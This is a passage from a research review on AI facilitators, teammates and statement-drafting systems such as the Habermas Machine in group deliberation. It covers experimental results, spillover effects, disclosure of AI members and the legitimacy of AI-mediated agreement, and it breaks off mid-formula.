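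This counts only weakly against the devil's advocate in quori. In the earlier experiment, all members saw the same information about each defendant, so there were no private facts to draw out. It also used GPT-3.5, a much older model than the GPT-5 behind quori, and only 17 groups had the version that challenged the majority throughout. In the hiring experiment, only 56% of people with the private quori saw a devil's advocate message, fewer than with the shared one, yet both versions did equally well. But nobody tested quori without its devil's advocate, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

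Better timing may also have helped quori, since GPT-4o wrote at fixed intervals and some people found it repetitive or felt rushed. GPT-4o's seven messages came to about 550 words in a ten-minute discussion, which left less time to weigh the facts it drew out. But GPT-4o still got people to share more despite its poor timing, so if timing explains the difference in decisions, it must have affected how people used the facts once they were shared.

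It is harder to tell how much the choice of model mattered, because the experiments also used different tasks and instructions. GPT-5 may have written more useful summaries or chosen better arguments than GPT-4o. GPT-4o was rated highly for summarising, which suggests that its main problem was not an inability to follow the conversation.

Group size is a weaker explanation. Members can stay silent more easily in a group of five than in a group of three, but GPT-4o substantially reduced that problem and decisions still did not improve. The city groups also had no more information to handle in total, since each task contained 30 facts or ratings.

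The most convincing explanations for the contrast are the measure of success, the starting favourites and the clear scoring rule. All three help explain why people in the hiring task could reach more correct unanimous votes while sharing only modestly more information, or no more. Córdova and colleagues suggest a future experiment in which every member starts with the same wrong favourite. If quori still helped, its design would be a stronger explanation for the improvement.

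### An AI that already has the facts

In the pilot-selection experiment, Zercher and colleagues also tested a more direct solution, giving the AI the private information. They added a chatbot called Alex, based on GPT-3.5, to teams as a member. People met face to face for up to half an hour and could consult Alex on a laptop. In some teams Alex had all 40 facts about the candidates, while in others it had only the facts that a third human member would otherwise have received.

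| | No AI | Alex with some of the facts | Alex with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human members per team | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Private facts mentioned | 39% | 58% | 79% |
| Teams that chose Gamma | 7 of 25 (28%) | 8 of 28 (29%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |

When Alex had all the facts, it more than doubled the success rate. It could recommend the right candidate and list the reasons, which makes it an AI teammate rather than a facilitator. The teams still had to decide whether to believe Alex, but at least one human member had seen each fact it gave and could confirm it.

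Teams whose Alex had partial knowledge showed the same pattern as in the city experiment. They mentioned more private facts than teams without AI but made the right choice no more often. This Alex had reason to recommend one of the weaker candidates, and some of its facts were on nobody else's sheet. People trusted it less, questioned it more and spent a lot of time discussing its unfamiliar facts. Most teams then chose a candidate whom at least one member had preferred before the discussion. These teams had fewer people, which makes the comparison less exact.

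Participants did not know how much information Alex had, so they couldn't tell whether its recommendation took everything into account. A workplace assistant with access to some of a team's files creates the same uncertainty. If it can read every candidate's application and references, it may be able to combine them before a hiring panel meets. But it won't have what a panel member remembers from working with one of the candidates unless that person mentions it.

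## How an AI member changes the way people treat one another

Researchers use the term spillover for an AI's effect on how people deal with one another outside their own exchanges with it. An AI can have this effect without adding a fact or winning an argument. Suppose an AI in a team's chat calls a late delivery "a trust issue". The next day, one member repeats the phrase to a colleague, and the two end up discussing trust instead of the delivery schedule. The AI has affected both the wording and the topic of a conversation it took no part in.

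Spillover is hard to measure because people who work on the same task tend to use the same words anyway. Two people answering complaints about a streaming service will both say "buffering", whether or not an AI said it first.

### Borrowed words and attention

Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, dealt with this problem by comparing two styles of the same AI. They had 97 people answer five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made its suggestions warm and empathetic for some people and formal for others. Each person then discussed the work face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used.

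The researchers counted how many words in each spoken remark had also appeared in that person's session with ChatGPT, then repeated the count using the session of someone who had the other version. The overlap was 3.00 words per remark with the person's own session and 2.79 with the other person's (p = 0.0185). The shared task can explain the 2.79, but not the extra 0.21, which is about one word in every five remarks. The difference remained when they left out remarks that mentioned the AI.

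The effect is small, and it was measured in an interview about the task straight afterwards, where one would most expect to find it. The experiment shows that an AI's style carries over into later speech, but not how people would have spoken without an AI, because every participant had used one.

In a second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams spent 40 minutes on a video call working out the hidden rules of a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. An AI called the Puzzle Master played recorded messages at fixed intervals. Half the teams heard useful hints and half heard misleading or irrelevant ones. The voice was a human actor's for half the teams and synthetic for the others.

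After the AI mentioned one of the puzzle's main elements, the share of mentions that used the AI's term for it rose by an average of six percentage points, and by 15 points when the AI gave useful hints in a human voice. Teams also talked more about whatever the AI had just mentioned, as expected, since hints are meant to direct attention. Even when the AI was unhelpful, teams' use of its words for minor things such as the gems rose by an estimated 11 points. Participants generally didn't trust the AI, and 77% did not consider it a member of the team.

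The AI may also have affected how united the teams felt. "We" was the most common pronoun in teams that heard useful hints in a human voice, but was rare when a human voice gave bad hints. Teams that heard bad hints in a robotic voice seemed to unite against the AI. However, each version was tested with only five teams, so one talkative team could account for much of this. The evidence that the AI changed how much members agreed on strategy is also weak, because the reported test statistic and p-value don't match.

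Riedl and colleagues concede that a printed instruction sheet would probably have similar effects. But a manager can check the sheet before handing it out, and can't do the same with an LLM's messages because it writes new ones in every conversation.

### Why a little randomness helps a stuck group

The idea that a machine can change how people act towards each other is older than LLMs. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) recruited 4,000 people to play a game in 230 networks of 20 players. Each player chose one of three colours, and the group succeeded when no two connected players had the same one. Players could see only their direct neighbours' colours. In most of the networks, three simple bots replaced three of the people.

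A group can get stuck even when every player sensibly picks the colour that clashes with the fewest neighbours. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) describes the smallest case, with six players and two colours. Players A and B are neighbours. A's other neighbours are A1 and A2, and B's are B1 and B2.

| | A | A1 | A2 | B | B1 and B2 | Clashes |
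|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group is stuck | red | blue | blue | red | blue | 1 |
| A picks blue at random | blue | blue | blue | red | blue | 2 |
| A1 switches to avoid a clash | blue | red | blue | red | blue | 1 |
| A2 switches to avoid a clash | blue | red | red | red | blue | 0 |

In the first row, A clashes only with B. Switching to blue would end that clash but create two new ones, with A1 and A2, so A stays red. B stays red for the same reason, and the other four stay as they are because they have no clashes. The group has not succeeded because A and B still clash, but nobody can improve their own position by switching.

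A's random move makes things worse at first, but it gives A1 and A2 a reason to switch, and their moves solve the puzzle. This doesn't work every time, because A will go back to red if it gets another turn before either of them moves. When Jones and colleagues worked through every possible start for six simulated players with no randomness, the group got stuck in 29 of 120 cases (about 24%).

Too much randomness breaks up good arrangements before the group can finish. The bots in the 2017 experiment made a choice every 1.5 seconds, and picking at random from three colours changes a bot's colour two times out of three. If three bots choose at random 10% of the time, at least one of them will drop a suitable colour about every eight seconds. At 30%, this happens about every three seconds, which gives the people around them little time to adjust.

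The results fit this explanation. When bots made 10% of their choices at random and held the three best-connected positions, the median time to a solution fell from 232.4 seconds to 103.1 (p = 0.015). This was the only one of nine combinations of randomness and position that clearly beat the all-human groups. In the same positions, bots with no randomness reduced the number of clashes but made the unresolvable ones last longer. Bots with 30% randomness increased the number of clashes but shortened the unresolvable ones.

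The successful bots also changed how people played with each other. Well-connected people made more random choices, and people at the edges of the network made fewer. Unresolvable clashes became shorter, even between people who had no connection to a bot.

In simulations by Jones and colleagues, randomness got in the way when each player had many neighbours, because players could already see enough to choose well. In a three-person committee chat, unlike in this game, everyone sees every message. Random remarks would probably just be distracting, since even a devil's advocate has to make relevant objections.

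### The effect of an AI's tone

A machine's tone can change how much people talk to each other. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020), 51 groups of three people built railways in a tablet game with a small humanoid robot. If one player failed a round, the whole group failed. After each round, the robot made a vulnerable remark, such as admitting a mistake, commented neutrally on the game, or stayed silent.

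People whose robot made vulnerable remarks talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, compared with 124 seconds with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of this talk was between humans, totaling 178 minutes across all the groups with the vulnerable robot and 83 minutes across those with the neutral one. People with the vulnerable robot also described their groups as more fun. The neutral robot spoke just as regularly, so the content of the vulnerable robot's remarks prompted the extra talk.

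AI can also affect a conversation by writing part of it. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2023) examines suggested replies, which people can send as their own with a click. These already made up 12% of messages sent through Gmail in 2017. According to *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes the study's findings, people can be less satisfied when they suspect that an AI wrote a message, even if communication has improved.

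LLMs made it possible to test the effects of tone using AI members that pass for human. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human–AI Collaboration*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) had 224 students in 97 groups of three discuss a film plot by text for ten minutes. Thirty groups were all human, and in the rest the third member was secretly a model based on GPT-5. The model was supportive in 33 groups, praising and building on people's ideas, and contrarian in 34, questioning those ideas and offering alternatives. Both versions checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted half the time, so they were due to speak equally often.

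Yan and colleagues used the same method with 905 people in 572 groups. Some groups discussed a film plot, some ranked items for surviving a winter plane crash, and some debated whom a self-driving car should protect. Each group had up to two AI members.

The table compares groups of two people and one AI with all-human groups. Psychological safety is the feeling that members can speak up or take a risk in the group without being punished.

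| | Jin and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion with a supportive AI | More often moved from an idea to agreement and then a combined proposal | Rated better |
| Discussion with a contrarian AI | More challenges, less building on ideas | Rated worse |
| Satisfaction with a contrarian AI | Lower | No clear change |
| Psychological safety with a contrarian AI | Lower | Lower |
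| Individual performance afterwards | No clear change in creativity | Better survival rankings with a contrarian AI, otherwise no clear change |

In the bigger study, the contrarian AI lowered psychological safety by 0.67 standard deviations and the rated quality of discussion by 0.86, both large effects. The supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 but had no clear effect on psychological safety.

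In 38% of the student study's groups with a contrarian AI, someone proposed an idea, a challenge followed and a later message combined several ideas, compared with 13% of all-human groups. These counts include the AI's own messages, and the AI made most of the challenges, so they don't by themselves show that the people thought more critically. A challenge was 17 percentage points more likely to lead straight to a new idea in all-human groups. People may find it easier to build on an objection from someone who doesn't object to everything.

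The extra challenges didn't make people more creative either. Each student wrote a short plot before and after the discussion, and software measured the range of ideas in each plot. Scores improved about equally in all three kinds of group. This measure could miss a better plot that used a narrower range of ideas, and it assessed what each person wrote alone, not what the group made together.

In the survival task, by contrast, people who had talked it over with one other person and a contrarian AI improved their own rankings by 0.88 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. This makes sense because the task has an expert solution, so an objection can expose a mistake. As with the AI devil's advocate that Chiang and colleagues tested, participants reached better answers but did not give better ratings.

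The two studies may share some data, because they come from the same research group, report identical results from a pilot test and have similar numbers of people in the matching film-plot groups. Comparisons with all-human groups are also inexact because the AI took a person's place. Comparing the supportive and contrarian versions of the AI avoids this problem, and students with the contrarian version were still less satisfied and felt less safe.

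### Could groups forget how to organise themselves?

If an AI always notices the quiet member, people may stop looking out for that person. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this argument about citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public discuss policy. They compare skills such as listening, reasoning and guiding a discussion to muscles that weaken without use. In their view, an AI that decides who speaks takes over such a skill, while one that privately advises a novice facilitator helps to build it. They also argue that members lose practice if an AI hands them a finished summary of their views, but not if it gives them a draft to revise together.

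This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but an experiment with a robot gives it some support. In *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* (Sebo, Dong and colleagues, 2020), two people worked with a robot for 15 minutes while a third worked in another room. The third then joined them as an outsider for a second task. In some of the 39 groups the robot only answered questions. In others it also gave hints, praised people by name for their ideas and said things like "mm hmm".

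Outsiders spoke more after the robot supported them by name. But the original pair gave them fewer small signs of attention, such as "yeah", than pairs did in groups where the robot only answered questions. Sebo and colleagues suggest that people felt less need to encourage the outsider because the robot was doing it. The supportive robot also talked more and sometimes interrupted people because its replies came late, so it may instead have left people less time to encourage the outsider.

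In the colour game, people near bots that never chose at random became less experimental and so got stuck more often. A very consistent AI could make a group more rigid in the same way, though choosing colours is far simpler than running a meeting.

Other studies found benefits. The vulnerable robot led people to talk more with each other, and the slightly random bots improved play even between people who weren't directly connected to a bot. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 research review, describes a randomised trial in which AI suggested how to reply to people seeking emotional support. Participants who received suggestions expressed more empathy, especially if they had struggled to do so before, and showed no sign of relying too much on the tool. This doesn't show that they would keep the skill without the suggestions.

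To test for a loss of skill, researchers would need to give groups an AI facilitator for several meetings, take it away, and compare them with groups that never had one. The group experiments described above each lasted a single session, so they can show that people leave a job to a machine while the machine is there, but not that they forget how to do the job. The risk is probably greatest for new teams, which might never develop these skills.

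### Telling people that a member is an AI

People are poor at spotting a hidden AI in a short text chat. Participants in the study by Yan and colleagues did only slightly better than guessing. They correctly identified 30.8% of the AI members but also mistook 27.6% of the humans for AI.

Jin and colleagues told students that they would be working with "two other online students", which was false for everyone in a group with an AI. They hid the AI because people who know about it bring expectations that could mask the effect of its tone. Both studies had ethics committee approval and told participants the truth afterwards, and Yan's team received no complaints. This is a reasonable defence of deception in a ten-minute experiment, but it doesn't justify hiding an AI on a hiring panel, where the decision affects someone's career and the panel may never learn the truth.

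A hidden AI also misleads people about what others think. In some groups in the larger study, one person was grouped with two AIs. If both disagreed with that person, the apparent majority contained no people. Someone who knew this could still consider the AIs' arguments, but wouldn't mistake them for the views of two colleagues.

Telling people about the bots need not remove the benefits. Shirado and Christakis repeated their colour game with 340 people who knew about the bots, and the groups took about as long to finish as groups that didn't know. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), bots changed who was connected to whom in a game about contributing to a shared fund. Cooperation rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end, and the bots were effective even when people knew what they were. Those bots didn't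 have to persuade anyone in words, so the results may not carry over to an AI that argues.

The finding on suggested replies shows that suspicion is harmful in itself. Hiding an AI does not prevent suspicion, and people are sometimes suspected too. If colleagues know that any member of an online group might be an AI, they may lose trust in someone whose writing is unusually polished. Clearly labelling the AI would also protect the human members from this suspicion.

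Yan and colleagues argue that disclosing that a teammate is an AI is not enough on its own, because the AI's tone had much the same effect after they accounted for how well people could detect the AI. They therefore recommend that organisations also set limits on an AI's tone, and avoid constant criticism from it where people most need to feel safe speaking up. Their evidence about disclosure is weak, since guessing that a teammate is an AI is different from being told. The Puzzle Master experiment supports their point better, because its teams knew they were listening to an AI and mostly distrusted it, but still picked up some of its words.

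## Drafting statements that a divided group can accept

When a group is divided over values, such as whether 16-year-olds should vote, an AI can draft a statement that both sides would accept, giving them something to act on or argue from. It can't help by pointing to the right answer, as it might when a hiring panel is looking for the best candidate.

The best-known system for drafting such statements is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built at Google DeepMind and tested in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It works like a mediator who meets each party separately and then proposes a statement to all of them.

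### From private opinions to a shared text

A group of about five people spends 15 minutes on each question.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion, in 65 words on average.
2. An LLM drafts many candidate statements for the group from these opinions.
3. A second model, called a personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which candidates the group sees.
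5. Members rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner from their real votes.
6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft and select revised statements, and the members rank these too.
7. Members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The group therefore holds a real election after a simulated one. The simulation lets the system try out dozens of drafts without anyone having to read them all. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulation's predicted rankings and voting rule did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people endorsed.

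Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older LLM, with extra training on the ratings and rankings of earlier participants. In the designers' comparison, this system seemed to do better than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was given only written instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also long out of date, so a current model might not need the extra training.

### A vote with three members and three statements

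The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. Suppose Ana and Ben want to lower the voting age to 16 and Chloe doesn't. The system has drafted three statements: lower it for every election, try it in local elections first, or teach politics in schools before any change.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Every election | Local trial | Lessons first |
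| Ben | Lessons first | Local trial | Every election |
| Chloe | Local trial | Lessons first | Every election |

If only first choices count, the three options tie. When the options are compared in pairs, the local trial beats each of the others by two to one. Ben and Chloe prefer it to "every election", and Ana and Chloe prefer it to "lessons first". The local trial wins, although Ana and Ben, the two people who want a lower voting age, each put another option first.

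Now suppose Ben changes his ranking to match Ana's. "Every election" beats both other statements by two to one and wins, even though Chloe ranks it last. Under the Schulze method, a statement that more than half the members rank first always wins. The method can produce a compromise when the majority is split over the wording, but it doesn't protect a minority when the majority agrees.

If the system instead judged each statement by how well it satisfied the group's least satisfied member, the local trial would win the second vote as well, because nobody ranks it last. DeepMind tried a rule of this kind, among several others, in an earlier system. Such rules have to compare how strongly different people feel, and Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 assessment that this may reward anyone who exaggerates.

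The Schulze method also handles near-duplicates, which an LLM is likely to produce when asked for dozens of drafts. If each person voted for only one statement, two almost identical versions of a popular statement could split its supporters and let a less popular one win. The Schulze method avoids this by comparing statements in pairs.

### Better statements than human mediators wrote

To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups. One randomly chosen member of each group was trained as the mediator and offered a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The others saw one statement from this person and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and also endorsed it more strongly. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but the difference in endorsement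 remained after the researchers controlled for length.

Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine's advantage therefore seems to come more from better writing than from fairer treatment of the two sides. The human mediators were amateurs, so a professional might have done better.

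The criticism step improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in all, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers had 245 other people criticise a statement and then rank revisions. The machine had written some of the revisions without seeing the criticisms, and people ranked these below the ones that used their criticisms.

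### Less division, but more movement towards the majority

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group of five split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. In the same three sets of groups, agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person switching sides in a group of five usually changes the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one switch in every five discussions. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

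Reading other people's opinions was not enough to cause this. Another 372 people rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their agreement did not change. An exploratory analysis also suggests that a good statement brings people closer whether a person or an AI writes it. When a group preferred the human mediator's statement, its members' views converged by a similar amount.

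The majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. Overall, people's views moved towards the majority.

The text of the statements, however, shifted toward the minority after revision. The researchers used software to place each opinion and each group statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree", then estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side. The minority made up 29% of members on average, and its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Revision gave the minority some of the protection that the voting rule does not, probably because minority members objected more to the first draft and the system then used their objections.

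### A citizens' assembly without conversation

Most participants came from an online research site. For a more realistic test, the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023, and every group worked through the same nine questions.

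Agreement within groups rose again, and on five questions there was some evidence that opinion across the whole assembly moved in one direction.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the prison population | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

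Views on Brexit did not change at all. The evidence is stronger for prisons and asylum than for the other three questions.

If many groups move the same way, the AI may be pushing them. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned towards a position and how many members moved to it (p = 0.152). With this much data, the result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The test also measured only how far a statement leaned, so it could miss the effect of a persuasive argument in a balanced statement.

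Unlike an ordinary citizens' assembly, the assembly did not include expert evidence or fact-finding. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts either, so if the members of a group are misinformed, the statement they agree on may be inaccurate.

### What later work has changed

In a 2026 assessment, the designers still found relatively little research on how well LLMs support deliberation in practice. Later studies have done more to change the interpretation of the results than to replicate them.

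One concern is whether convergence is a good measure of success. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses two large online events in which people from 32 countries discussed policy with each other. People who only answered the surveys converged consistently, while those who deliberated converged on some issues and moved apart on others. Deliberation almost always reordered people's opinions, so that their positions beforehand were a poorer guide to their positions afterwards. A group can therefore deliberate seriously and end up more divided. The eight-point rise shows that the Habermas Machine does what its designers built it to do, but not that its users thought harder about the question.

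Scaling up to large groups is also harder than it looked. In 2024 the designers had tested groups of up to five, but argued that newer models could take in a thousand opinions at once. *Habermolt* (2026) accepts that AI can combine that many opinions, but points out that people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This saves time, but people miss the deliberation that might have changed their minds.

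### A set of statements instead of one

A committee that must publish a joint policy needs one text, but a council that wants to know what residents think may need several, because a single agreed statement can hide disagreement the council should hear about.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for the second case. The system turns participants' written opinions into a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict each other. Each statement is meant to represent an equal share of the participants.

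They define this goal precisely and call it balanced justified representation. A slate of k statements for n participants qualifies if every participant can be matched to one statement, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), so that no group of at least n/k participants has grounds to object. A group has grounds to object if there is a possible statement that all its members rate at or above a certain level, and they all rate their own matched statements below that level.

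Suppose 60 of 100 people favour a new road, 40 oppose it, and the slate has five statements, so each represents 20 people. Two statements in favour and three against would fail, because at least 20 supporters would be matched with a statement against the road when they would prefer one in favour. Four in favour and one against would fail because at least 20 opponents would be matched with a statement in favour. Three in favour and two against would pass, provided that people on the same side are happy with the same statements.

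The system builds the slate one statement at a time. To choose five statements for 100 people, it looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the search with the remaining people.

This always meets the definition if the AI's answers are perfect. Suppose 20 people had a valid complaint because they would all have rated some other statement "excellent". When the system assigned a statement to the first of them, all 20 were still available, so the search could have found a statement that 20 people rated "excellent", and it must have chosen one at least as good. That first person therefore got a statement they rated "excellent" or better, and has no complaint.

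The guarantee does not cover a group of 15, which is too small to have a claim to one of the five statements, however strongly its members agree. The proof assumes that an LLM can predict everyone's ratings exactly and always find the best possible statement. But in tests on a survey about abortion, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, worked out how much such errors weaken the guarantee. If the predicted ratings are wrong by up to one point and everything else is perfect, a slightly more elaborate method still works, but a group's matched statements may fall up to two points short. If the LLM's drafts attract only 80% of the supporters that the best statement would, a group needs to be 25% larger to be sure of representation, for example 25 people instead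 of 20. Nobody knows the largest error that a given LLM will make, so these formulas show how the guarantee weakens as errors grow, but not how strong it is in a real consultation.

Fish and colleagues also tested the whole system on people, using the views on abortion of 100 US residents to produce five statements, which they showed to 100 other people. Three statements supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of hardship. After the researchers matched 20 people to each statement, 84 of the 100 said that theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

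When the researchers simply gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked for five statements, 78 people said the same, so most of the success came from having five statements and a good language model. The more elaborate system left less room for complaint, though. A valid complaint would have needed 20 people who shared a preference for one of the other slate's statements. The largest such group had five members for the elaborate system and nine for the simple version.

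### Proposing what to discuss next

The two designs described so far work on opinions that people have already written. Dynamic Deliberation, developed at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, alternates between AI drafting and human discussion. After each round, the AI writes statements the group might agree on and people vote on them. The AI then suggests what they should discuss next to refine or extend their agreement.

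For example, people discussing the minimum wage might agree that pay should keep up with rents but disagree about small shops. The Habermas Machine would ask them to criticise a draft about pay. Dynamic Deliberation could ask them whether these shops should have more time to raise wages. They might then find a compromise that none had written at the start.

*Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from the lab, reports that this produced more nuanced conversations, and that participants preferred both the conversations and their outcomes. The effects were strongest among people with the most extreme initial views, which is encouraging because one would expect them to resist a compromise. However, choosing the next question gives the AI more influence than drafting does. If it always picks the point closest to agreement, the group may never reach the issue that divides it most. Steering of this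 kind is also a risk with live facilitators.

### Public consultations

Governments already use related tools. In the largest case, residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, spent a month in early 2025 proposing ideas for the city's next 25 years and voting on each other's. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* reports that nearly 8,000 people took part, about one resident in ten. They posted 3,940 ideas and cast more than a million votes, an average of more than 125 each. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes how Sensemaker, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then sorted the results into 12 topics and 70 subtopics for a public report.

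The AI had a modest role. People wrote the ideas and cast the votes, so anyone who doubted the summary could compare it with the original ideas and votes. But one in ten people chose to take part, and they may have wanted different things from the rest.

Jigsaw went further in We the People, a project with the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation. In September 2025, more than 2,400 Americans from all 435 congressional districts discussed freedom and equality online. AI asked them follow-up questions and used their answers to draft statements, which they then voted on. This produced 26 statements, most with over 80% agreement, according to *Visualizing "We the People"* (2026).

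Vague wording explains some of that agreement. Power 107's *AI polling* quotes one statement that the law should apply to everyone in the same way. Two people can vote for it and still disagree about nearly every law that would put it into practice. A drafting system that aims for high approval will tend to produce such statements unless someone asks for more specific ones.

Showing that a consultation changed a decision is harder. Washington, D.C., was the first American city to use deliberation.io, a platform the Stanford lab helped build. More than 100 residents took part in a July 2025 session that combined the platform with in-person group discussions. Their main request was for a single, simple way to reach city services, according to *AI Public Listening Session* (2025), a report by the city's technology office (OCTO). The office promised to use the feedback to guide its spending,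 but it also described the feedback as validating a $4.5 million investment in the city's websites. If that money was already committed, the residents mostly endorsed an existing plan. The online part stayed open for months afterwards, and it doesn't check whether users live in the city, because officials also want to hear from commuters, as StateScoop reported.

### Is an optimised agreement legitimate?

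People may accept an AI's statement because they think a machine is impartial. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised this objection to the Habermas Machine in a letter to Science in May 2025. According to a summary by MINT Lab, a philosophy of AI research group, they argue that participants' trust may rest on a misunderstanding of the system, whose designers had to choose how to train the models and count the rankings. Someone who knew that a different voting rule would have produced a different "common ground" might have been less willing to endorse the result.

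In the experiments, groups also converged around human mediators' statements, so people don't need to believe in a neutral machine to move closer together. Participants also criticised the first draft and usually preferred the version revised in response, which suggests they weren't simply deferring to a machine. But neither result shows how much perceived neutrality contributed to the 56% preference. Researchers could find out by showing people the same statements, labelled as an AI's work for some and a person's for others. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra also calls for research on whether people judge the same words differently depending on who they think wrote them.

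In their 2026 assessment, the designers concede that an LLM's opacity can undermine the legitimacy of what it writes. They propose building fairness into each part of the system and monitoring it continuously. The voting rule is the easiest part to make fair, because anyone can inspect it and a group could choose a different one. The predicted rankings are harder to make fair. If the reward model predicts fluent writers' preferences more accurately than other people's, the simulated election will favour the fluent writers, and changing the voting rule won't fully correct that. The group's real vote is a safeguard, but members can choose only among the drafts that the simulation selects.

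A deeper objection is that none of this is deliberation. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine overvalues agreement, confines people to a private exchange with a computer, and reduces their role to supplying and rating opinions. Sætra adds that the researchers measured endorsement but not whether people came to trust or respect those who disagreed with them. The machine's name is also open to dispute, as *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus.

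Tessler and colleagues anticipated some of this in 2024. They wrote that a group statement can describe a disagreement as well as a shared view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account without agreeing with all of it. They also accepted that participants lose the chance to build relationships when mediation is private, and recommended using the system inside a larger process. The 2026 assessment goes further by leaving live discussion to human moderators or other software.

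This is a good defence of using the Habermas Machine to draft statements for an assembly whose members also talk to one another. It doesn't justify replacing an assembly with the machine, and participants in the experiments didn't talk to one another. The evidence on mutual understanding is also thin. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* reports that nearly 80% of participants in We the People felt they understood other people's views better, but it doesn't compare them with people who simply talked.

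Some conflicts are about power more than understanding, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* points out. Landlords and tenants might both endorse a statement in favour of affordable homes and still fight over a cap on rents. A slate of opposing statements would make that conflict visible, but somebody would still have to decide whether to introduce the cap.

It therefore matters whether people can reject what the AI has written. At the end of a third of the discussions in the main experiments, participants said that their own original opinion expressed their view better than the final group statement, but the last vote had offered them only two AI drafts. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a stronger check, in which participants also vote on statements that other participants wrote. Participants would adopt the AI's slate only if none of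 those statements revealed a large enough group that the slate had failed to represent.

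## How a facilitator shifts the decision and the sense of being heard

An AI facilitator in a live discussion can change what the group decides by choosing which proposals to repeat and what to ask about. It seems to have less power than a system that drafts the group's statement, because members still write their own messages and make their own choices. Steering is any shift in the group's decision that the facilitator causes, intended or not.

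Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran two experiments in which 879 people divided $7,200 of real donations between charities, and found signs that the AI facilitator steered the groups' decisions. Participants praised the AI for including everyone, although it did not even out how much each person spoke.

### Dividing a charity budget

Each group of three completed three rounds, each with three charities from a list of nine. Members privately split a budget between the three charities, chatted for five minutes, then privately split it again. The average of their final splits was the group's decision. Groups that agreed more had more influence over where the $7,200 went, so members had a reason to look for a split they could all accept.

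Study 1, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short instruction to help the group agree on exact percentages, and each group had a different model in each round.

Study 2, with 675 people, compared two versions of a Gemini facilitator against having no facilitator, and each group again tried all three conditions. One version summarised people's views and pointed out where they overlapped or clashed. The other looked for six problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and asked questions to fix any it found. Both had instructions not to introduce ideas of their own.

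To measure agreement, the researchers used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. With three people and three charities, the formula simplifies to:

score = 100 × (1 − W/T)

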